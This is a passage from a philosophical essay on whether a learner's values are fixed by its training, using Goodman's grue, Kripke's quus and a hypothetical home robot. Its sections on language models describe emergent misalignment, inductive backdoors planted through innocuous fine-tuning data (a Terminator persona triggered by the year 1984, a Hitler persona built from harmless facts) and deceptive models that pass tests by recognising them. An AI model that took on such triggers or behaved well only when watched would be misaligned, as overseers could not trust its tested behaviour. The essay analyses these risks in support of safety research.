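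A model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before and 60% after would have a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Identical examples had broad effects in one model and almost none in another. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size.

Some of that spread has more ordinary causes. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may just be incompetent. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning left part of it untouched. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset. But the models in between also ranged considerably, from 0.197 to 0.306, and these explanations don't obviously apply to them.

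A more basic doubt is that the effect may not be generalisation at all. A chatbot has already been trained to behave well, and further training on almost anything might erode that. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question site, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. Both produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. Domingues and colleagues, however, found almost no effect when they trained on good answers to the same prompts as their harmful ones. Erosion may account for part of the effect, but it doesn't explain why bad answers do more damage than good ones.

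*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that small details of the data can affect such results. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the difference in answer length between the two sets of examples. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

### From language models to the robot

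In these experiments, a language model learns to imitate example answers. It has no separate value function, and the tests measure its answers, which are at best indirect evidence of what it values. Li and colleagues used only this kind of training and left reinforcement learning as an open question. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which training with reward also produced emergent misalignment, after models learned to exploit flaws in their rewards. That training is closer to the robot's case, although those models had also first been trained on human writing.

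The text a language model has already read probably matters a great deal. It gives the model a well-developed concept of harm before anyone shows it insecure code, so the wide concept can receive credit from the start. The delta rule gives stronger features larger shares of the credit, and something similar may explain why the general solution is easier to learn. The robot starts with much less knowledge. If its early world-model represents Anna vividly and other people hardly at all, the same rule would favour the narrow concept. We therefore can't infer from GPT-4o that the robot will care about humans in general.

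The dependence on the learner's own representation seems more likely to carry over, since the robot also scores new things by how much they resemble old ones. If so, the value it assigns will fall gradually as things become less similar to Anna in its representation, rather than dropping sharply at the boundary of her family or of humanity. Her brother, who looks like her, may score well, and so may a talking doll that smiles the way she does. The plumber, who wears a dust mask all day, may score lower than the doll.

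## Concepts that diverge after training: Goodman's grue

The designers could have invited the plumber in or bought a talking doll during training, and the robot would have learned from the rewards what each was worth. They can't run such a test for a concept that diverges from the intended one only after training. Goodman set out the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the concept "grue".

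### Green and grue

Goodman started from David Hume's problem of induction. However many green emeralds people have seen, it doesn't follow logically that the next one will be green. Hume's answer was that repetition gives people a habit of expecting more of the same. Goodman thought this answer was incomplete, because people form such habits from some regularities and not others. For example, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect that the next piece will, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect that the next man is.

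An object is grue if somebody examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller looks at today is grue, and so is a blue one that stays in the ground until after t. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before t.

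The natural objection is that "grue" mentions a date and "green" doesn't. Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", for things that somebody examines before t and that are blue, and things that nobody examines before t and that are green. A person who grew up with these two words could define ours from them:

green = grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise

blue = bleen if examined before t, and grue otherwise

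For that person, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* concludes that the two languages are symmetrical in grammar and meaning, so no grammatical or semantic test can separate the words fit for induction from those that aren't. Mentioning a time also doesn't always make a term unfit for induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the Big Bang", which cosmologists can use in good hypotheses.

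Richard Swinburne proposed a test based on how people apply the two words rather than how the words are defined. People can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but they can't tell whether it is grue unless they know whether t has passed. When the two words lead to different predictions, he said, we should trust the one that we can apply without the date. This breaks the symmetry between the words, but only by relying on human eyesight. A creature whose eyes changed their response at t might see grue directly and need to know the date to recognise green. Which concept a learner can apply without the date therefore depends on its inputs and how it processes them.

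### Smiles until June

Suppose the robot's training ends on 1 June, and a face counts as "smown" if the robot sees it before 1 June and it is smiling, or sees it from then on and it is frowning. The hundred rewards fit "smown" as well as they fit "smile", and they also fit a vast number of other concepts. A robot that valued "smown" would bring Anna coffee to make her smile until the end of May, then try to make her frown, perhaps by hiding her keys.

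Unlike "gavagai", "smown" has a clear referent, and a film of the robot's behaviour in June would quickly show which concept it valued. But the designers want to know in May, before the concepts diverge.

The designers have one advantage over people who examine emeralds, because they can set the robot's internal clock forward to July during training and watch what the robot does. The robot can treat June differently only if it has some signal that June has come, such as this clock. The delta rule shows how much this test could help. Suppose the robot has two features that are both present at every rewarded smile, "smile" and "smile before June", and a third, "frown after 1 June", that is never present. All three weights start at zero. The first two features share the credit equally and end at 0.5 each. The third stays at zero, because the rule changes only the weights of features that are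 present.

On 1 June, the score for Anna's smile therefore drops from 1 to 0.5, while her frown still scores 0. This robot won't start hiding her keys, but it will value pleasing her half as much. If the designers had also rewarded some smiles with the clock set to July, training would have given "smile" a weight of 1 and "smile before June" a weight of 0.

So this learner's inductive bias excludes "smown" and many other bent concepts (ones that change direction after training), but not "smile, while training lasts". The result also depends on the starting weights, which in neural networks are usually small and random. If the weight for "frown after 1 June" had started at 0.2, it would still have been 0.2 after a thousand rewards. The designers also can't fake every sign of the date. A robot that read the news might notice an event in June that nobody could have predicted in May.

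### Goodman's answer: entrenchment

Goodman's own solution relies on the history of the words. People have used "green" to make predictions many times and have hardly ever used "grue", so "green" is, in his terms, much better entrenched. A hypothesis is projectible, or fit for predicting new cases, if some examined cases support it, none contradicts it, some cases remain unexamined, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden by a better-entrenched one. A new word isn't necessarily at a disadvantage, because it can inherit entrenchment from related words. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the first three conditions and neither is better entrenched, neither is projectible.

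Goodman offered entrenchment as an account of how people choose between concepts, and didn't claim to have shown that they choose correctly. In a community that had always predicted with "grue", that concept would be entrenched too. Howard Kahane's 1965 paper *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argued that the theory fails even as a solution to Goodman's own problem.

The robot has something like entrenchment in blocking, which gives a concept that has already earned credit an advantage over its rivals. But the robot has no such history at its first reward, and later its history reflects the order in which the designers happened to train it. It is also hard to say what has become entrenched. We can look up whether jewellers wrote "green" or "grue", but the robot has no written record of its predictions. It has only an internal pattern that was active for every smile in May, all of which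 were also smown.

### Twenty extra bits

Another answer is that "green" is simpler. Ray Solomonoff made this idea precise in the 1960s, by giving each hypothesis a prior probability that depends on the length of its shortest description:

prior = 2^(−L)

L is the length in bits, or yes-or-no choices, and each extra bit halves the prior. A bent concept has to specify when it bends. Specifying one minute in the next two years takes about 20 bits, because two years contain 1,051,200 minutes and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A bent concept that is 20 bits longer than "smile" therefore starts with about a millionth of the prior of "smile". The rewards can't narrow this gap, because both concepts predict all of them.

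But there is a bent concept for each of those minutes, and a million concepts, each with a millionth of the weight of "smile", together weigh about as much as "smile" does. The switch to frowns also has to be described, though. If that takes another 10 bits, the bent concepts together have only about a thousandth of the weight of "smile".

However, a bend at the end of training, which the designers have most reason to fear, is also one of the easiest to describe if the robot already has a concept of being in training. If "smile in training, frown afterwards" takes only 12 bits more than "smile", its prior is 1/4,096 of the prior of "smile". A bend at an arbitrary minute would take 30 more bits than "smile", making its prior about a billionth of that of "smile".

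Goodman's symmetry also affects a preference for simpler concepts, because the length of a description depends on the language. Suppose one language has a short word for "smile", another has short words for "smown" and its opposite, and in each language it takes 20 bits to define the other's concept. Each concept then has the shorter description in its own language.

| Concept | Length in the "smile" language | Length in the "smown" language |
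|---|---|---|
| Smile | 100 bits | 120 bits |
| Smown | 120 bits | 100 bits |

In the first language "smile" is a million times more probable, and in the second "smown" is.

The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov proved independently, limits such disagreements. It concerns languages in which one can write any computer program. For two such languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis x,

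L_A(x) ≤ L_B(x) + c

The constant is the length of a program in A that interprets B's descriptions, and it is the same for every x. Swapping A and B gives a similar limit in the other direction. The lengths of a hypothesis's shortest descriptions in the two languages therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the hypothesis is.

That is useful if the learner keeps getting feedback. Such a learner can predict yes or no by adding up the priors of the surviving concepts on each side and choosing the side with the larger total. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining prior weight. If the true concept has a prior of 2^(−L) and all the priors add up to at most 1, the learner makes at most L mistakes. Using the "smown" language raises the limit for "smile" from 100 mistakes to 120, which hardly matters over a million predictions.

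But the theorem doesn't determine which of two concepts is simpler. The two languages in the table satisfy it with c = 20 and still rank the concepts in opposite orders, and a real translation program could be hundreds or thousands of bits long. The limit on mistakes also assumes that somebody corrects each one. If the rewards stop on 1 June, nobody corrects the mistakes after that, and even if the rewards continue, one mistake may be too many when the learner is powerful enough to do something irreversible.

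### Natural properties

David Lewis thought the world itself breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue". In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. Things that share them really resemble each other, and the laws of nature are about them. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Lewis in effect measured simplicity in a language whose basic terms name the perfectly natural properties. "Grue" needs a longer definition than "green" in that language, so it is less natural, whatever words people grow up with.

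He also used naturalness to explain what words and thoughts are about. If several candidates fit someone's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. This view is called reference magnetism because natural properties seem to attract reference. Reference magnetism would rule out the reading on which the robot's concept of Anna refers to the kettle, since many of the robot's other concepts would then have to stand for very contrived properties. It would also favour "smile" over "smown" as a description of what the robot values.

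Lewis's appeal to naturalness is a principle for interpreting the robot, and it can't change what the robot will do. If the robot's wiring will lead it to seek out frowns in June, then "smile" doesn't fit its dispositions, and naturalness only decides between candidates that do fit. Even where the principle applies, it might not favour the right candidate. By Lewis's measure, the firing of a detector seems more natural than a pleased person, because it is just a current in a small circuit, while a definition of a pleased person in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long.

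Some philosophers avoid this result by also counting the kinds studied in biology and psychology as natural. "Pleased" may count as more natural on that view, but so might "looks pleased to an observer."

Evolution is one way naturalness could get into a learner. In his essay "Natural Kinds", Quine suggested that animals inherit a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection shaped it because animals whose groupings led to good predictions left more offspring. Selection has only ever worked on the past, so it can't have eliminated a sense of similarity that will start grouping things differently next year. But it can explain why eyes don't contain date-dependent machinery, which would have taken resources to build and brought no benefit. The designers can apply the same reasoning to the robot, because a value function with no input that reveals the date can't start valuing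 things differently on a particular date.

### Is the intended concept the simpler one?

Real learners rarely acquire concepts that, like grue, change arbitrarily after training. But a learner can avoid such concepts and still acquire a simple one that its designers didn't want. The agents in CoinRun, for example, ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

Wentworth argued in *Alignment by Default* (2020) that simplicity might help here. As Byrnes summarises the argument in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the desire we hope to instil is relatively simple, while a detailed model of how people collected the training data is more complicated but fits the data better. Some form of regularisation (Wentworth suggested noise) might then lead the learner to the simpler desire by discouraging it from fitting every detail.

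We can estimate what noise would do. Suppose the intended concept is 100 bits shorter than a concept of the detector, and a fraction ε of the rewards are flipped at random. In each situation where the two concepts disagree, the reward favours the detector concept by an average of

(1 − 2ε) · log₂((1 − ε)/ε) bits

With 1% noise this comes to about 6.5 bits, so about 15 such situations use up the 100-bit advantage. With 10% noise it is about 2.5 bits, so it takes about 39. More noise therefore delays the point where the advantage is used up, but it doesn't change which concept wins in the end unless half the rewards are flipped, in which case the robot learns nothing. Wentworth's proposal would have to work while the separating situations are still rare.

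Byrnes doubts that the intended concept has this head start. His example is an AI that we want to value "don't be misleading", when "don't get caught being misleading" fits the rewards at least as well. The AI has to model what the other person believes to apply either concept, so "don't be misleading" isn't clearly simpler. Byrnes is fairly sure that the AI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" first, because it is more directly connected to something the AI can observe, the annoyance of people who catch it. If so, stopping the training early wouldn't help, because the value function would have been moving toward the wrong concept from the first update.

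Some other intended concepts look worse than a simpler rival when we spell them out. "Do what the person wants" presumably means doing what they would approve of if they knew all the consequences. "Do what the person will approve of" drops the condition about knowing the consequences, so it is shorter, and it also predicts a human grader's rewards better.

People easily misjudge such comparisons because they search for solutions with human minds. Some biologists once expected selection between groups to make animals restrain their breeding when food was short. When Michael Wade selected laboratory populations of flour beetles for small numbers, the beetles ate more of each other's eggs and larvae. Restraint was the solution biologists thought of most readily, but that did not make it the easiest one for selection to produce.

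Byrnes's argument is persuasive for a value function that starts from nothing, though he doesn't measure the length of either concept. For a learner trained on human writing, honesty could be the shorter concept, because the learner may already have a compact version of it, much as GPT-4o had one of harm. The dispute is therefore partly the old one about description languages, since "Don't be misleading" is short if the world-model already contains the concept but long if the value function has to build it.

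### What the world corrects

The world-model will probably contain many of the concepts that people use. Trees resemble each other in so many ways that almost any learner that had to predict a forest would benefit from grouping them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds end up with roughly the same high-level concepts because the world is structured that way.

But much less follows from the hypothesis about what a learner will value. Suppose the robot's world-model had learned that coffee makes Anna's face smown. On 1 June it would predict a frown, she would smile, and the prediction error would start to correct it. Suppose instead that the world-model is right and the value function gives a high score to "smown". On 1 June the robot correctly predicts that coffee will make Anna smile, so it doesn't bring her any. Nothing she does can show the robot to be wrong,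 because it hasn't made a false prediction about her. Only a reward could correct the value function, and the robot no longer receives any.

A good world-model makes it easier for a learner to value trees or people than an arbitrary collection of things. But if the model represents Anna, her smile and the camera accurately, the learner could still come to value any of the three.

Byrnes adds that these shared concepts may themselves depend on the date. New technology changes which groupings are useful. An AI deciding whether to introduce a technology has to judge the world that would result, where the most useful concepts may differ from the ones it learned.

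### A model that is told it is 1984

Language models have learned dispositions that depend on the date without seeing examples of the behaviour on both sides of the change. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*, a killer robot reprogrammed to protect people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year, although those goals were not in its fine-tuning data.

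The examples fitted both "protect people" and "act like the Terminator", which means protecting people in some years and killing them in 1984. The second concept is more complicated by any ordinary standard, but the model's earlier training had included text about the films, so the whole character, including its change of sides, was already available as a single concept before the fine-tuning. Past usage, which Goodman relied on to exclude concepts like grue, supplied such a concept in this case.

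In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on outdated names for 208 species of birds. When asked questions unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training examples also fitted the narrower concept "use old names for birds".

A third dataset contained 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and none identified him by itself, so a designer who checked them one at a time would have found nothing to remove. But the model fine-tuned on them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

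Chance can also matter. The researchers trained models to take on the persona of a US president when a prompt contained a code in which some of the digits gave that president's number. They left the codes for two presidents out of the training data. Some models responded correctly to the missing codes, while others that differed only in their random seed did not. Byrnes had similarly predicted that if an AI stops updating its desires early, which ones it keeps may depend on the order of its training and even on the random seed.

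Like the experiments with insecure code, these used imitation rather than reward, and the researchers chose the training material to produce the effect. The year 1984 was also a cue in the prompt, which is easy to test once someone suspects it. So the experiments don't show that a model trained for ordinary purposes will change its goals on the day its developers release it. But stories about machines that behave well until people trust them are common in language models' training data, so a model trained on them may need very few bits to describe "helpful until release".

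## Whether there is a fact about what the learner values: Kripke's rule-following argument

Goodman's puzzle is about which concept the evidence supports, so it leaves room for a fact about which concept a learner values. If a model is going to be helpful only until its release, for example, something about it today makes that true, even if nobody finds it in time. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presents a sceptic who argues that there is no fact about whether people mean one thing or another by their words. The same argument applies to what a learner values.

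### Plus and quus

Suppose Anna has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody has some limit of this kind, and Kripke chose a low one to keep the example short.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum Anna has done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and disputes only that plus is the function she meant.

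As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic grants Anna a perfect memory and full access to her own mind, so he isn't doubting her memory. If she still can't find anything that made her mean plus, he concludes that there was nothing. He has in effect watched the complete film of the garden, and he thinks every word is like "Smokey". His conclusion also covers the present, because if nothing could have made Anna mean plus last year, nothing can make her mean it now.

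Kripke called this "insane and intolerable". He presented Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he described.

To answer the sceptic, a fact would have to fit plus rather than quus across all numbers, including those Anna has never encountered. It would also have to show why she ought to answer 125, not merely why she does.

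### The candidate facts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* counts ten candidates in Kripke's book. Anna's past use of "plus" fails at once because it fits both functions. She might say that she learned a general method: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But she has also used "count" only a finite number of times. Perhaps she meant "quount", which agrees with counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps when at least one of them has 57 marbles or more. Any further rule she cites to explain "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

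Her dispositions look more promising. On the dispositional view, Anna means plus because she would answer any question of the form "x + y" with the sum. That rules out quus as the sceptic first defined it, because she was disposed to answer 125 even before anybody asked.

Kripke's first objection is that Anna's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished hearing them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and then nothing she is disposed to say favours either function. His second objection is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Some people habitually forget to carry, and answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If their dispositions determined what they meant, these people would mean a function for which 28 is correct, and they would never be mistaken. Finally, the sceptic asked what Anna should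 say, which can't be settled by a fact about what she will say.

Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, Anna might be disposed to add numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Anna would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't give her the potential to be world champion. Kripke thought that nobody knows what a person with so much extra brain would do. She might go mad, or start answering in a quus-like way.

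Jared Warren (2020) addressed the problem of mistakes. He proposed that Anna means plus if she reliably gives the sum when she is sober, rested and clear-headed, and the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that someone who meant a quus-like function but kept getting it wrong could have the same disposition.

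Anna could also build a calculator and say that it embodies what she means. But any actual calculator has a limited display, and its parts can wear out. Whether an odd output is a fault depends on what its designer meant it to do, so the calculator can't settle what the designer meant. She could say that plus is the simpler hypothesis. For Kripke, simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is a fact here for the hypotheses to be about. (Lewis disagreed, and thought that the greater naturalness of adding is part of what makes it true that people mean it.)

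The remaining candidates for the fact about what Anna means are states of her mind. If a feeling or a picture accompanies the word "plus", she has to interpret it before she can use it to work out 68 + 57. Meaning plus might also be a state of its own kind that consists of nothing more basic. Kripke called this suggestion desperate, although he admitted it might be irrefutable. He couldn't see how a state of a finite mind could already cover infinitely many sums.

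### Correction by other people

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that none of these facts exists, and tries to show that talk of meaning doesn't need them. He asks when people may say that somebody means plus, and why saying so is useful. Suppose a customer hands a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", and the grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. His customers may say that he means five by "five" as long as his answers usually agree with theirs and his mistakes are of a familiar kind. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 is not a familiar kind of mistake. Saying what people mean by their words is useful because it helps customers tell which grocers they can rely on.

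On this account, it makes no sense to ask whether a person considered in isolation is following a rule, because whatever answer seemed right to her would count as right.

Blackburn objected that a community is in the same position as a single person. Its members have done only finitely many sums, and they will all die before they reach very long numbers, so their agreement fits plus and the redefined quus equally well. If their agreement were the standard, whatever seemed right to all of them would be right. Another objection is that people can use sentences about meaning correctly or incorrectly even if those sentences do something other than state facts. Something must then determine which uses are correct, and the sceptic can ask what it is.

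### Boghossian's reply

Boghossian's survey "The Rule-Following Considerations" (1989) rejects both the dispositional view and the sceptical solution, and argues that Kripke's case is weakest against the primitive state. Most of the other candidates try to explain meaning in terms of something that isn't meaning. Their failure would show that there are no facts about meaning only if every real fact consisted of more basic ones. Kripke would also need to show that a state can't have a content of its own, and he says little more than that such a state would be mysterious. Boghossian therefore favours the view that facts about the content of thoughts are irreducible.

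This is a reasonable reply to the sceptic, but its later development makes it useless to the robot's designers. In 2015 Boghossian argued that because our dispositions are finite, if facts about meaning are determinate, other facts don't fix them. Two people could then be physically identical while one meant plus and the other meant a function that differs from plus only for numbers neither could reach. Likewise, two robots with identical weights and circuits could value different things. Inspection wouldn't reveal the difference, and neither robot's plans would ever depend on it.

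### The robot in the speaker's place

Suppose the robot appears to value humans. Let a "quuman" be a human in any scene small enough to fit in the robot's memory, and a kettle in any larger scene. The designers want to know what makes it true that the robot values humans rather than quumans.

The reward history can't settle whether the learner values humans or quumans, because every reward came from a small scene. The functions that training or evolution gives to a learner's parts can't settle it either, because they also come from a finite history, in which responding to quumans would have earned the same rewards as responding to humans.

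Dispositions settle more. A robot that values "smown" (smiles before 1 June, frowns after it) is disposed in May to hide Anna's keys in June, and one that values smiles isn't, so the two robots differ before anyone sees the difference. But a robot's dispositions can't distinguish humans from quumans, because the two differ only in scenes it can't take in.

The weights explain the robot's dispositions. But a scene too large for its memory has no list of features, so the weights give that scene no score.

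Anna's extra brain is a fantasy, but engineers often give machines more memory. What the robot would do with a very large scene depends on how they connect the new memory to the old. One upgrade might keep the robot's feature for humans intact, another might scramble it, and a third might require more training with new rewards. So the question of what this robot would pursue with more memory has an answer only for a particular upgrade, and the designers can look for that answer before they let the upgraded robot out of the laboratory.

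The last candidate is the designers' intentions. The designers meant the robot to value humans, which gives them a standard for judging it. But their intention affects the robot only through what they build and reward, so the robot could violate it for its whole life without failing at any goal of its own. The sceptic can also ask whether the designers meant humans or quumans. Here the sceptical solution has some practical use, because the designers can correct one another when they disagree about a case, and Anna can correct all of them.

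### The coat stand

One winter afternoon the robot brings coffee to a coat stand on which Anna has hung her coat and hat. This is a mistake if the robot values humans, but correct if it values "humans, and coat stands in bad light". As with the woman who forgets to carry, calling it a mistake seems to require a fact about what the robot should have done by its own standard.

Part of the difference, however, is in what the robot would do next. Suppose serving something it values is worth 1, the effort of fetching the coffee subtracts 0.5, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance the figure is Anna and a 30% chance it is a coat stand. It can first switch on a lamp and look, which subtracts 0.05, and then fetch coffee only if it is worthwhile.

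| What the robot values | Fetch coffee in the dark | Switch on the lamp first |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.30 |
| Humans, and coat stands in bad light | 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.30 |

The first robot gives something up to have the lamp on, while the second prefers the dark. When we say that the first robot made a mistake with the coat stand, we are partly predicting that it would give something up to avoid repeating it.

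The case is different if the robot would repeat the mistake whatever it learned. Suppose it kept serving the coat stand with the lamp on, even after touching the wooden pole and hearing Anna laugh at it from the stairs. The designers could say that it values humans and always mistakes this coat stand for one, or that it values humans and this coat stand. If both descriptions imply the same behavior in every possible situation, the designers lose nothing by not choosing between them.

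For safety, the designers need to know what the robot will pursue in the situations it could reach, and they need their own standard for what would be bad. They don't need a further fact about what the robot ought to do according to its own values. If the robot locks Anna in the kitchen, the emergency is the same whether it misunderstood "happy" or understood the word and valued something else. The remedies may differ, since explaining the word might correct a misunderstanding, but that is still a difference in what the robot would do.

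Nobody can forecast a large network's behaviour from a list of its weights, so people have to summarise it with a phrase like "it values humans" and extrapolate from the summary. This makes the predictive question very hard, but the difficulty is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy. Apart from chance events, the machine and its surroundings determine what it would do in June. They may not determine a tidy summary, as with the robot whose four weights were all 0.25, but an untidy summary would still support predictions.

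### Preferences and mistakes in people

A machine that serves someone else's values can't ignore the question of mistakes so easily. Every night Anna sets her alarm for six, and every morning she turns it off and sleeps until eight. She may want to get up at six but lack the willpower, or she may want to sleep and merely like the feeling of setting an alarm. A robot built to help her has to decide whether to get her out of bed at six.

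Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) analyse this problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which stands for what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, or policy, π, and has to find a pair for which

p(R) = π

Many pairs fit, and some of them are absurd.

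| Planner | Reward | What Anna wants |
|---|---|---|
| Does what is best | Whatever she does is good | To set the alarm and ignore it |
| Does what is worst | Whatever she does is bad | Anything but what she does |
| Acts the same whatever the reward | Nothing matters | Nothing |
| Does what is best, except when drowsy | Being up at six is good | To get up |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity doesn't rule out the absurd pairs. Adding a few lines, such as "call whatever π does good", turns a complete description of π into any of the first three pairs. Conversely, any pair that fits contains a description of π, because running the planner on the reward produces π. The first three pairs are therefore within a fixed number of bits of the shortest possible pair. The fourth, which most people would find sensible, also has to describe when Anna's planning fails, so it may well be longer.

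The missing information has to come from assumptions that behaviour doesn't supply, for example that regret is a sign of a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other constantly and mostly agree on them. A robot might learn them from people, but it would first have to treat what people say about regret as evidence.

The robot's designers are better placed than an observer of Anna, because they wrote its planner. They know it picks the plan with the highest score, so they can't confuse a robot that seeks smiles with one that hates smiles and plans badly. A language model usually has no separate part that an engineer labelled as the planner, so its designers mostly lack this advantage.

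### More than one explanation of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the algorithm its parts carry out. If each network had only one correct explanation, the designers could use it to determine what the network values without relying on behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks have only one such explanation. They trained small networks on logical functions, such as "one or the other but not both", and searched systematically for explanations that met the field's usual criteria.

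They found many explanations for the same network's behaviour. Different circuits within the network could each reproduce that behaviour, and a single circuit could have several logical interpretations. When they started from an algorithm instead and looked for the parts of the network that carried it out, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

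Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to a language model with random weights, which couldn't do the task, so the match in effect came from the complicated translation. This is close to the trick of exchanging Anna and the kettle throughout the robot's world-model. Researchers can block it by allowing only simple translations, but they have to assume that networks encode their concepts simply.

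Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The part of the robot's value function that depends on who is in the kitchen was 0.25 for "Anna" plus 0.25 for "human". If only one person is there at a time, this is equivalent to 0.5 for "human" minus 0.25 for "human other than Anna". One engineer will report that the robot gives Anna a higher score than it gives humans in general, and another that it takes points off for anyone who isn't Anna. Both descriptions predict a score of 0.5 for Anna and 0.25 for the plumber.

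The engineers will disagree about how to change the network. The second engineer might want to delete the penalty for strangers, expecting the plumber's score to rise to 0.5. That works only if the network contains a separate part for strangers. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that explanations predict behaviour and allow people to control it. That standard suits the designers if they also test the predictions in situations they didn't use to find the explanation.

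### Arvan's argument that nobody can verify alignment

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks no such testing could ever be enough. He published what he calls a proof in the journal AI & Society, and summarised it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A large language model can encounter an unlimited number of situations, and researchers can test only a tiny share of them. In particular, no safety test has covered a model that really has power over humanity.

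Arvan compares two functions that a model might have learned. The first is to tell people the truth, and the second is to tell people the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both fit everything researchers could observe before that date. The date has now passed, which rules out the second function but not similar ones with later dates. Arvan concludes that researchers can never know whether a model has learned a misaligned goal until it misbehaves, and that interpretability research can't help, because its findings also fit both functions. He thinks people can make AI behave acceptably only the way they make each other behave, through police, armies and social pressure.

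The same reasoning would rule out far more than knowledge of AI. All the evidence for the law of gravity also fits a law that is the same until next Tuesday and different afterwards. Everything Anna knows about her sister fits both "honest" and "honest until she has access to Anna's bank account". If this reasoning shows that nobody can know whether an AI is aligned, it also shows that nobody can know whether a bridge will stand tomorrow. It also undermines Arvan's remedy, since the evidence that punishment deters people, or machines, fits the hypothesis that punishment will stop working next year.

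The number of functions that fit the evidence doesn't determine how probable any of them is. Arvan concludes that researchers would probably discover a misaligned goal only after it had done damage, but to support that probability he needs an account of which functions training tends to produce. The learning rules in the earlier examples strongly favoured some functions over others. Examining the model's internals could also distinguish the two functions, because researchers can look for whatever in the model responds to the date, although they may miss it.

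Arvan has a better point about strategy. Unlike a planet being observed, a model with a misaligned goal could have a reason to behave well in tests, and he notes that models can often tell when they are in one. Suppose a deceptive model recognises each test with 99% probability, independently of the others, and misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise one. It has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests and a 0.7% chance of passing 500. If researchers initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was deceptive, 500 clean results would lower that to about 0.07%. But if a deceptive model would recognise every test, the probability stays at 10% however many tests the model passes.

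So the value of testing depends on how well the model can distinguish a test from real use, which researchers can investigate like any other ability. The hardest case is a model with real power over people, because nobody can safely create that situation as a test, and a convincing imitation may be impossible. This is a serious reason for doubt about the most important situation, but it comes from particular facts about models and tests, not from the fact that infinitely many functions fit any finite history of rewards.

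### Quus as a test for language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (October 2026) use Kripke's argument in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* to criticize how researchers evaluate language models. In their argument, a model's training data correspond to Anna's past sums, and a benchmark, even one with unfamiliar questions, adds only finitely many more examples. They also consider Kripke's communal solution, and point out that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is scored against a fixed record of past judgments.

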